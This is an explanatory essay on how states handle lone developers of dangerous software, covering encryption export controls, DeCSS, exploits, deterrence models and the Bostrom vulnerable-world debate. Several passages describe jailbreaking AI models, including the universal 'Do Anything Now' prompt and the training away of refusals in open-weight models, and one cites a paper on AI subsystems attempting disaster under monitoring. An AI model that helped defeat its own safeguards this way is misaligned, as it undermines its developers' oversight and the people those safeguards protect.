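# How governments respond to lone developers of dangerous software

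## Who lone developers are and what governments can do about them

A lone developer is a person, or a small informal group, that writes and releases software without a large organisation behind it. Most of this software is of no interest to governments. Occasionally a state regards one of these programs as a security matter, but files are so easy to copy that the developer can distribute it worldwide before any official has heard of it. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, inside the United States in June 1991. Five years later, *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) described it as the de facto worldwide standard.

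In such cases, states worry about dangerous capabilities, meaning things the software lets its users do that the state would rather keep scarce, such as hiding messages from an intelligence agency or breaking into other people's computers. Officials judge which capabilities are dangerous, and their judgement can later seem mistaken. Nearly all of this software is also dual use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Encryption, for example, hides both drug smugglers' plans and ordinary people's bank details.

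One person can also build more than before. In January 2026 the security company Check Point exposed VoidLink, a kit for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, with more than 30 add-on modules. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026), the company's analysts first thought a coordinated team had built the kit over many months. They then found working files, left unprotected, that pointed to a single developer using an AI coding tool. The files included plans for 20 to 30 weeks of work, but Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* reports that the work took under a week and produced more than 88,000 lines of code.

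### Code, exploits, jailbreaks and weights

Programmers write source code, which is text in a formal language that other programmers can read. A computer can run it only after another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. Source code is therefore both a piece of writing and, once compiled, a working tool, and American judges have emphasized different aspects of it. Fletcher (1999), in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice et al*, a case about encryption, likened source code to the equations of mathematicians and the graphs of economists. Newman (2001), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, a case about DVDs, agreed that code can be speech, but pointed out that a cook must understand a recipe and act on it before it has any effect, whereas code may need only a click. The law here is awkward in large part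 because both descriptions are accurate.

Almost all programs contain flaws. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow, such as run a stranger's program. Security researchers write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and lets defenders test whether a repair holds. Researchers and criminals can use the same exploit. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that one toolkit for professional testers includes EternalBlue, a set of Windows exploits that reportedly leaked from the US National Security Agency and was later used in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

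A jailbreak targets an AI model instead of an ordinary program. It is input that gets the model to answer a request its company trained it to refuse, typically by wrapping the request in extra text. That text can be plain English, so the person who writes it doesn't need to know how to program. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, where the same added text works on many unrelated requests, from those that work on one or a few. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that circulated in ChatGPT's early days, was universal.

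A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic on them. Training sets these numbers, which encode the model's tendency to refuse along with everything else it has learned. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, fix weaknesses and block customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it, including by training away its refusals, and the original maker cannot repair the downloaded copies.

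In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption, because officials feared they would lose access to foreign communications if it spread. Some lone developers published their encryption software without a licence, and others challenged the requirement in court.

DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, appeared in 1999. It was made by a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two people he had met online. Film studios sued an American magazine publisher for posting it. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but an appeals court cleared him, according to AFP's *Setback for Hollywood movie empire as DVD Jon acquitted* (2003).

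Exploit researchers have dealt with governments longer than other lone developers have. Governments have at various times threatened them, hired them and written exceptions for them. Their disputes with software makers led to coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes it only after an agreed time for repair.

The newest group of lone developers is people who jailbreak AI models or strip the safeguards from open-weight ones, and it includes both hobbyists and paid testers. So far, governments have dealt more with the companies whose models are attacked than with the people themselves.

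### Knowing, writing, publishing and using

Someone may know how to defeat a software lock, write a program that does it, publish the program, or use it against a victim. Breaking into another person's computer is a crime in most countries, but knowing how to do it almost never is. The disputes are about writing and publishing such programs, and laws differ on when these are illegal.

Even the distinction between knowing how to write a program and writing it is less clear than it seems. Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician in the case Fletcher decided, had described one encryption method in a paper with equations, in two computer programs, and in English instructions that followed the programs step by step. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export any of the three.

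The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the American statute behind the DVD case, has separate rules for publishing a tool and using it. Newman explains that one provision forbids getting round a digital lock, and others forbid trafficking in tools for doing so. A person can therefore break the law by posting a program without ever having copied a film. The Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty takes the same approach to hacking tools. Its *Explanatory Report* argues that criminals' demand for tools creates a black market, so the law should prohibit dangerous acts "at the source", before any break-in.

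That reasoning is hard to apply to dual-use tools, and the treaty's drafters debated the problem at length. An offence limited to tools with no lawful purpose would have been nearly impossible to prove, while one covering every tool would have left only the defendant's intent to distinguish criminals from legitimate manufacturers. The drafters settled on covering programs designed or adapted *primarily* for committing an offence, required specific intent, and excluded tools for authorised testing.

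British law distinguishes more finely between making a program and supplying one. Under the part of the Computer Misuse Act headed *Computer misuse offences*, making a program is a crime only if the maker intends it to be used for an offence. For supplying one, it is enough that the supplier believes it is likely to be used that way. A researcher who writes an exploit out of curiosity and keeps it is therefore at less legal risk than one who hands it over expecting it to be used in a crime. The maximum sentence is two years.

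All these rules depend to some degree on what the developer knew or intended, and a file on a public website is poor evidence of that. The legal scholar Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, gives the example of virus code posted online, which helps both people trying to block viruses and people trying to spread them. He also cites a 2003 court filing in which the US government argued that telling people about a security flaw could violate federal hacking law only if the speaker meant to help intruders, and not if the aim was to get the flaw fixed. The audience also matters, and publishing something to everyone is usually harder to punish than telling a chosen few. Volokh would generally permit speech that makes crime easier, but one of his exceptions, as summarized in Princeton CITP's *Recommended Reading*, is telling a few people who the speaker knows are likely to commit the crime.

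### Four strategies

Monitoring means watching developers, forums, hosts or accounts to learn who is building what, and it includes the warnings that follow. The state has to know where to look and which of many half-finished projects will matter, and the second is harder. It can start without contacting anyone. The aim is to gain time, and sometimes a chance to talk a developer out of a release. However, careful developers are hard to spot. Check Point Research found that the more capable users of AI for malware leave far fewer traces in open forums, and it learned that VoidLink had a single author only because that person made mistakes.

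Under co-option, the state hires, pays, funds or directs developers so that their skill serves its aims. It must know which developers are skilled and what they want, which might be money, recognition or a cause. It needs to reach only willing developers, so it doesn't need proof of wrongdoing or an extradition treaty. A mild version is the bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules. Companies run these as well as governments. A researcher who reports a flaw for a fee gives the software's maker a chance to repair it. Developers who distrust the government, or who want to publish, may turn the money down.

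Prosecution covers investigating, charging and punishing the person who wrote or released the software, and it requires the most from a state. Officials need to know who the developer is, and they need evidence, an offence that fits and a defendant within reach of their courts. A conviction stops one person, at least for a while. The software is usually public by then, so much of a conviction's value has to come from deterring others, as prosecutors intend. The trial judge in the American DeCSS case (a private lawsuit, though the government joined it to defend the statute) knew that copies were all over the internet but hoped that the ruling would "serve notice on others".

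Tolerance means leaving developers alone. Often this happens by default, because nobody in government has noticed or cared, and it then requires no knowledge. A government can also announce its tolerance through a policy or a legal exception. One form is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research from legal action or account suspension. Its aim is to keep people looking for flaws and reporting them. To offer one, the state must have judged that open research does more good than harm, and it must reach the whole research community, since researchers won't change their behaviour because of a promise they haven't heard. Inaction gives developers much weaker assurance. For example, when the prosecutor William Keane dropped the PGP investigation in January 1996, he cautioned people against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export". McCullagh (1996) passed his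 remark on to a mailing list of encryption enthusiasts in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*.

### Licences and intermediaries

Publishing software is not ordinarily a crime, so the offence a prosecutor needs often comes from a licensing rule. Such a rule makes it a crime to publish or export certain software without official permission, and the state does not have to show that the program hurt anyone. For example, Arthur reported in *The Independent* that the United States classed PGP as a munition and that exporting it without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison. Other laws, such as the British and American ones on hacking and copyright tools, ban specific acts directly instead of requiring a licence.

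Under the US Constitution, requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, a legal bar that applies before publication, and courts allow those only in narrow cases. AI may also change too quickly for the kind of licensing that governs nuclear and chemical plants, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes instead that the law presume AI developers partly responsible when someone uses their systems to cause serious harm.

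States also act on intermediaries, the companies between a developer and a user, such as code hosts, model hosts, cloud providers and AI providers. A company is easy to find and to contact about legal matters, and it can remove a file or close an account while investigators are still looking for the developer. AI providers that check customers' identities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, can also revoke access for anyone they catch jailbreaking the models on their servers.

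But pressure on a company also affects its other customers. In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time.

### What would count as success

The most direct measure of any of these strategies is how much harm it prevents, such as break-ins, thefts and injuries. This is hard to measure because no one can observe what would have happened without the strategy. If a government restricts a program and no disaster follows, the restriction may have worked, or the program may never have been very dangerous.

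Delaying harm is a more modest goal than preventing it, and often a more realistic one. A delay is useful if defenders use the time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) applies this reasoning, proposing that AI companies warn governments early about dangerous abilities in their models and help them develop countermeasures. Defenders' preparedness is worth measuring separately from delay, since preparation can help even when the software is released on schedule. CNAS makes a similar recommendation for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills, suggesting that the government could help strengthen likely targets.

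The strategy can also harm defenders, and that harm has to be subtracted from any gain. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that broad limits on AI's hacking abilities could penalise the many researchers who would use those abilities to improve security, and suggests giving authorised researchers access that other users lack. Fletcher found evidence of a similar harm in the encryption case, where some people in the field had begun to censor themselves for fear of hurting their future licence applications.

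Arrests and removed files are much easier to count, but they are poor substitutes because they record only what officials or companies did. An arrest does not recall copies of the software, and removing a file matters only if the people who would misuse it cannot get it elsewhere. CNAS proposes more useful questions for judging a jailbreak, including how dangerous the unlocked material is, whether it was already available, and how many people can reproduce the method. These questions would work equally well for an exploit. In 2021 the code host GitHub removed a demonstration exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* points out that notable hacking groups were already using those flaws widely, and that publishing such code after a fix is available is normal research practice. A tally of removals would count this as a success, but it probably did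 very little to hinder attackers, and it took away a convenient way for defenders to test their own servers.

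## Why a single release can defeat a strategy

If a government talks one developer out of releasing a program, somebody else may still publish an equivalent the following week, a problem similar to the one GitHub had with the Exchange exploit. Once that program is out, anyone can copy it. The strategy therefore fails unless it works on everybody who could have written the program.

### The arithmetic of many developers

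Suppose that N people are able to release a tool in a given year, and that each does so with probability p, whatever the others do. Any one of them holds back with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| People able to release (N) | Chance that each does (p) | Chance of at least one release |
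|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | about 87% |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 63% |
| 100 | 0.001 | about 10% |
| 10 | 0.02 | about 18% |

In the first row, each person is very unlikely to release anything, but the chance of at least one release is 86.7 per cent. Halving p would be an impressive result for any policy, but a release would still be more likely than not. To bring the chance down to 10 per cent, the state would have to cut p to about a twentieth of its value. Jailing one of the 100 people lowers the chance only to 86.5 per cent, unless it also deters the others.

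The number of people able to write a dangerous tool matters as much as how inclined each of them is to release it. If a tool is so hard to write that only ten people can do it, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 18 per cent with no policy in place. AI coding tools, like the one used to build VoidLink, probably increase the number of people who can write such tools.

Nobody knows N or p for a real tool, and p certainly differs from person to person. This variation can help the state. Suppose five of the 100 people each have a 30 per cent chance of releasing the tool and the other 95 each have a half per cent chance. The average is still about 0.02, and the chance of at least one release is about 90 per cent. If officials dissuade those five, the chance falls to 38 per cent. This reduces the risk much more than making all 100 slightly more cautious, but officials have to know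 who the five are.

### What a delay is worth

The formula covers a fixed period and does not show when in that period the release comes. If each of N people releases at a constant rate of r per year, together they release at a rate of Nr, and the expected wait for the first release is 1/(Nr) years. With 100 people and r = 0.02, the wait averages six months. Halving r doubles the wait to a year.

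The value of the extra six months depends on what defenders do with them. If a software maker needs three months to repair a flaw and get the repair onto its customers' machines, the tool has a 39 per cent chance of coming out first at the original rate and a 22 per cent chance at half that rate. Over a whole year the policy looks much weaker, because a release is still 63 per cent likely at the lower rate, but by then the repair is in place.

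Some releases cause problems for governments that no patch can fix. For example, a patch could not have restored officials' access to messages encrypted with PGP. Delaying PGP's release would have let them read messages for longer, which may have been valuable to them, but it would have done little to prepare them.

Even a month's delay can matter if a technology is dangerous in every month before defences are ready, as the philosopher Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He uses this point against developers who say that somebody else would build the technology anyway. He replies that if their work made no difference to when it arrived, the work would be a waste of their time. This is right in principle, but the difference can be tiny. In the example with 100 equally likely developers, one person abstaining delays the first release by about two days on average. The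 excuse is much weaker when only a handful of people could do the work.

### Deterring people who are not after money

Prosecution is supposed to lower p by making people afraid to publish. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gives the standard economic account of how this works. A person commits an offence if the expected utility, or satisfaction, is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment converted into money, and q for the chance of conviction. The expected utility is then

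q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

where U turns income into utility. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to a simple comparison: the person refrains when the expected penalty, q × f, exceeds the extra gain over honest work. Suppose selling a hacking tool brings in $20,000 more than the best legal job, and a conviction is as bad as losing $200,000. With a 5 per cent chance of conviction the expected penalty is $10,000, so the sale is still worthwhile. Above 10 per cent it isn't.

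The state can change this comparison by improving the alternative as well as by threatening the offender. Co-option improves the alternative, as when a bug bounty raises what a person can earn by reporting a flaw. Among threats, longer sentences seem cheaper than more investigators, and Becker suggests that this is why some governments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished them severely. He also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. In his model this is true only of people who like taking risks, and studies he cites of seven serious crimes in the United States fit that pattern. Lone developers may differ from the offenders in those studies, but if they have a similar taste for risk, one exemplary sentence would deter them less than a steady chance of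 a mild penalty.

Many lone developers have no financial motive. Becker's model can accommodate them because it includes "psychic" income in Y, the income from an offense, but the effect of punishment depends on the developer's motive. Curious people get most of their reward from making the program work. Publishing it adds little, so even a small penalty may deter them from publishing, although the program may still leak. Someone who believes that everyone is entitled to private correspondence gets the reward from releasing the program, and may be willing to accept punishment for that principle.

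People who want a reputation usually have to publish under a recognisable name, which makes them easier to catch, but a prosecution can also give them publicity. If that publicity is worth R to them, the expected penalty is only q × (f − R). When R is larger than f, a higher chance of prosecution makes the release *more* attractive. Few people would accept years in prison in exchange for publicity, but an investigation that ends without charges is much easier to bear. Zimmermann may have gained in this way, though it is hard to say how much of his prominence came from the investigation and how much from PGP.

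This flexibility is also a weakness, because if Y can include any satisfaction, the model can explain any decision after the fact. To predict how developers will respond to a threat of prosecution, officials need to know beforehand what those developers want.

### When well-meaning people disagree

Even if deterrence stopped everyone who meant harm, some public-spirited developers would still release dangerous tools by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, several people can each take some action alone, and each will do so only if it seems good for the world. Each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, so nobody is biased, but the action happens if even one estimate is above zero.

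Suppose a tool's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person must overestimate the value by more than one standard deviation to think the tool beneficial, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent. These figures come from the same release formula, with p now the chance of an honest error. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the parallel from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

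The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. One way to do this is to share evidence and discuss the decision. But people who hold the same exploit may not know of each other, and describing it to strangers may amount to releasing it.

Another way, which needs no communication, is for each person to ask before acting what the tool is probably worth, assuming everyone else has looked at it and decided against release. In practice this means releasing it only if one's own estimate exceeds a threshold well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. In the example above, if all four people adopt a threshold of 1, the chance of a harmful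 release falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If one of them ignores it, the chance goes back up to 21 per cent.

People can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a legislature, a professional body or a majority of those able to act. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and a conference at Asilomar the next year settled on guidelines. Coordinated disclosure is somewhat similar because the finder of a flaw gives up sole control over the publication date. Deferring to national law is less reliable. If countries' laws differ, the most permissive country determines what gets published, so the curse also applies among states.

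The obvious objection is that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Examples can't settle the question, and it would be very difficult to count cases fairly.

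For software, much depends on whether the release really is harmful. If the true value in the example is +1 instead of −1, one of the four will almost certainly publish, which is good, particularly if officials wrongly fear the tool. Encryption may well have been such a case. The model shows that harmful tools get released too often, but it doesn't help a government decide which tools are harmful.

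### Extreme cases and preventive policing

So far, releases have been bad but survivable. Bostrom asks what would happen if one weren't. He imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, for reasons ranging from ideology to extortion to curiosity. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make a catastrophe on this scale extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with each other. He defines such a catastrophe as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

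The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. If one person in a million belonged to this group, it would have about 8,000 members worldwide. The threat of punishment doesn't stop them. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because a disaster might take one such person or many thousands, and halving the group is a small change compared with that range.

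People who want to commit a massacre need not discover the means themselves. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a leading laboratory publishes a result, and a blogger who wants readers then explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The explanation reaches people who intend to kill, although neither the laboratory nor the blogger does.

He argues that the remaining option is preventive policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his deliberately unpleasant illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Encryption would be no obstacle, because the cameras would record what people typed. The system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days ahead, so he considers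 building it early and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" if the wrong people got control of it.

Bostrom doesn't say that governments should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance because he thinks they are well known. Critics sometimes miss this. In an exchange about *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which criticizes Bostrom, the essay's author accepted that Bostrom offers only a partial reason for surveillance, but still thought that narrower claim was wrong.

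The economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier version of the paper in a 2018 piece also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He objected that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He also doubted that individuals were becoming more destructive, and had not yet seen a data series that showed it. This was a fair challenge, but it predates current AI tools. The absence of a trend before 2018 is less reassuring now that such tools have helped VoidLink's author build more software, even though more software does not necessarily mean more damage.

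*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* questions the premises of Bostrom's argument, arguing that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The first point is true but does little to weaken the argument, which requires only a few such people. The second matters more for policy, because governments don't have to police a technology that nobody develops.

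In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković would start by mapping possible technologies and identifying the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. A detailed map might also help people who would misuse it. He also argues that repression creates some of the people Bostrom worries about. If so, universal surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to control. His main illustration is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, so the mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

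It is doubtful how much of this applies to software. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that cyberattacks were dramatically less destructive than nuclear weapons. A flaw in a program can also often be repaired, unlike a city's vulnerability to a bomb. His case for watching everyone depends on harms so large that a single failure is intolerable. When an exploit causes expensive but recoverable damage, a government can accept some failures and focus on limiting them.

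### When developers influence one another

The release formula treats every decision as independent. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to show that advanced AI systems are safe, calls the same formula naive for estimating the risk that one of many AI subsystems causes a disaster. Developers who saw one subsystem try and fail would watch the others more closely, so the risk depends on whether an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one. Governments can also learn from a failed attempt, but publishing a file rarely fails, so the first attempt they notice may be a successful one.

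Developers' chances are also linked when they rely on the same tools. Suppose all 100 people need the same component, such as a piece of leaked code, and it has an even chance of becoming available. With it, each person has a 4 per cent chance of releasing the tool, and without it none. The average p is still 0.02, but the chance of at least one release is 49 per cent instead of 87 per cent, and the state has one obvious thing to protect. But if the component gets out, a release is 98 per cent likely, and on average four people will publish.

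Once a program has been released, others can copy it and release it again with almost no skill, as happened with DeCSS. Publicity can matter even before a release, because people who learn that something is possible know where to look. Bostrom says the debate over whether to publish certain bird flu research probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He counts the American attempts to hold back strong encryption as another failure. But he points out that nobody would hear about a completely successful suppression, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

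Backlash can cancel the effect of deterrence without anyone noticing. Suppose each of 100 developers has a 2 per cent chance of releasing dangerous software. A court trial then frightens 90 of them, lowering their chance to 1 per cent, and angers the other ten, raising theirs to 10 per cent. A survey would find that nine in ten developers had become more cautious, but the chance of at least one release would have fallen only from 87 per cent to 86 per cent.

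## Requiring a licence before code is published

A licensing rule applies to everyone who might release a program, including people the government has never heard of, so officials don't need to work out who could write it or who is likely to publish it. Each developer has to apply for a licence, decide not to publish, or publish without one and risk punishment. The United States controlled encryption software in this way until 2000, when it dropped most of the requirement.

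### How encryption became a munition

The Arms Export Control Act authorises the President to list "defense articles" that nobody may export without permission. Presidents have delegated this work to the State Department, whose United States Munitions List runs from tanks to body armour. The list also included encryption, and according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Coverage depended only on what a program could do, regardless of who had written it, whether they charged for it or what its users wanted to hide. The entry therefore applied to a hobbyist's program for encrypting e-mail as well as to an army's cipher machine.

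The licence requirement had exceptions. *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a report for Congress, lists nine kinds of product that the State Department had released from its controls by the early 1990s, including smart cards, anti-virus software and banking equipment, as long as each used encryption only for its permitted purpose. Americans were also free to use any encryption they liked within the United States.

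If it was unclear whether the list covered a program outside these exceptions, its developer could ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling. If the department ruled that it did, the developer had to register as an arms exporter and then apply for a licence before sending the program abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave advice at both stages, considering how sensitive the product was and who would receive it. The department did not have to consider whether foreigners could already get something equivalent elsewhere, and the Act barred courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the list. This procedure made some sense for a company selling a finished product to a known customer, but a developer giving a program away to anyone who wanted it could not say who would receive it.

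Whether a commercial product could be exported depended largely on the length of its key, the string of binary digits that locks and unlocks a message. Each extra digit doubles the number of possible keys. Grimmett reports that the State Department generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys and let some software with 56-bit keys go to banks and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes. Trying every 56-bit key would take it more than two years, and trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. An intelligence agency could therefore break the encryption that the export limit allowed, although a nosy colleague could not.

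### When posting a file counts as an export

The State Department's rules counted disclosing controlled software to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, much as the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 depended on users' nationality. As Grimmett points out, this meant a cryptographer could in principle break arms-export law by discussing new work at an American conference that foreigners attended. In 1981, Justice Department lawyers had advised that requiring a licence from people with no link to any foreign enterprise, merely because foreigners might take the information abroad, was presumptively unconstitutional.

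The State Department's rules had no provision about the internet. The Commerce Department added one when it took over most encryption controls in December 1996. It defined "export" to include making encryption software available for transfer to people outside the country, whether from a website, a bulletin board or a file server. Because anyone in the world could download a file from an ordinary American website, posting encryption software on one counted as an export even if nobody abroad downloaded it. To avoid this, publishers had to take adequate precautions against foreign downloads, which meant controlling who could access the file.

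According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Commerce Department made exceptions to its licensing rules for most software that was already public, came out of fundamental research or was available from foreign suppliers. It withheld these exceptions from encryption software. Printed encryption code was exempt, so a developer could mail a printout of a program to anyone, but needed a licence to send the same text on a floppy disk. The government reserved the right to control even print if a scanner could read it easily.

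### The PGP investigation

Zimmermann finished PGP in 1991, while the Senate was considering a bill with a clause urging makers of communications equipment to leave the government a way to read messages. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" as a political statement and never intentionally exported it. That June someone posted the program to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that reached many countries. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann consistently denied putting it on the internet.

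Agents of the US Customs Service, which enforced the arms-export rules, questioned Phil Zimmermann in February 1993, about 20 months after his encryption program PGP began circulating. In September a federal grand jury in San Jose subpoenaed documents from two software companies. ViaCrypt was preparing to sell a commercial version of PGP, and Austin Code Works planned to publish a collection of encryption code. Prosecutors were also investigating a second person, whose name the defence lawyers kept out of the press.

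In 1995, with the investigation still open, MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a book in a scannable typeface. The State Department had decided a year earlier that it had no jurisdiction over another book of encryption code, so treating this one as a weapon would have been awkward. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used the same method on a larger scale, exporting a newer version of PGP as printed volumes. More than 70 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the program by scanning and correcting the pages, which took over a thousand hours.

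The investigation ended on 11 January 1996. In *News Release*, Dubois (1996) published the letter he had received from Keane, the prosecutor. It was two sentences long and gave no reasons. In a press statement, Keane's office extended the decision to "any individuals" connected with the Usenet posting, which also cleared the second suspect, and declined to comment further. Keane told one reporter that law and policy had not changed, and that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first", a remark that McCullagh passed on to the same mailing list.

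Dubois, a defence lawyer, guessed at several possible reasons. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Or it might have wanted to avoid a public argument about whether citizens should have access to private communication.

Less than a year later, the Commerce Department added to its rules a definition of "export" that covered internet posting, which fits his point about the word's meaning. That doesn't prove that the gap worried Keane. The problem may instead have been proving that Zimmermann knowingly caused the export, when someone else had apparently done the posting. Prosecutors were also running out of time, as federal law generally allows five years to bring charges and the posting was four and a half years old.

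Zimmermann faced a possible felony charge for three years. Six lawyers worked on his defence, mostly without pay, and supporters around the world contributed to a fund. The investigation did not take PGP out of circulation, and if it deterred other developers, it did so through fear, since it produced no ruling on what was legal. Peter Junger, a law professor, said in a statement filed in the Bernstein case, for example, that he had censored his own work to avoid breaking the rules. Dubois warned that anyone else who broke the export law would probably face prosecution.

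### Karn's disk

Philip Karn, a software engineer, set out to test whether the State Department would treat printed code differently from code on a disk. In February 1994 he asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several encryption methods printed at the back. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then submitted a disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a defense article. He lost two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

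He sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against him. Richey held that the Act barred him from reviewing the classification, but not from considering the claim that the rule violated freedom of speech. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code, and applied a test from a Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict expression for reasons unrelated to its message if it has an important interest at stake and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Richey reasoned that the government wanted to control the disk because of what it could do in a computer, which had nothing to do with ideas.

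Karn objected that the same code was already available abroad. Richey refused to consider this because he would not second-guess the President's foreign policy judgment that the spread of encryption would harm the country. He distinguished the disk from the book by relying on Karn's own admission that the printed code took more time and effort to use. In practice, the rule imposed a few days of typing on anyone abroad who wanted the code, which would deter a casual user but would hardly stop a foreign intelligence service.

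The ruling has little legal force. It came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. In 1997 an appeals court sent the case back because the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, and that department also refused Karn a licence. In February 1999 the trial court ordered a hearing on whether the disk was materially different from the printed code for someone building a working encryption system. Richey had thought this question easy. New rules in January 2000 exempted most public source code before any court had answered the question.

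### Bernstein and the opinion that vanished

Daniel Bernstein's program, Snuffle, was a less obvious threat than PGP. He wrote it as a doctoral student at Berkeley to criticise the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output, and nobody can practically run them backwards. Bernstein thought it was absurd to treat the two differently, because a programmer could easily build encryption out of a hash function, as Snuffle showed. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to publish it. After he sued in February 1995, the department conceded that the accompanying academic paper had never needed a licence.

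The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. In December she struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint. By then President Clinton had transferred the controls to the Commerce Department. His order said the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information in it. Bernstein challenged the new rules, and in August 1997 Patel struck those down too. She ordered the government not to enforce them, but put the order on hold while the government appealed.

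On 6 May 1999 a three-judge appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. Fletcher's majority opinion is mainly about the powers of the licensing officials. They could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no further guidance. Officials with that much discretion can punish critics without anyone being able to prove it, so applicants learn to keep quiet. Fletcher therefore allowed Bernstein to challenge the whole scheme without first applying for a licence and being refused.

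Courts sometimes let governments license speech if there are strict safeguards, and Fletcher looked for two of them: a short, fixed deadline for the decision and prompt review by a judge. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Officials had to hear appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of immediate danger to the nation that can justify a prior restraint.

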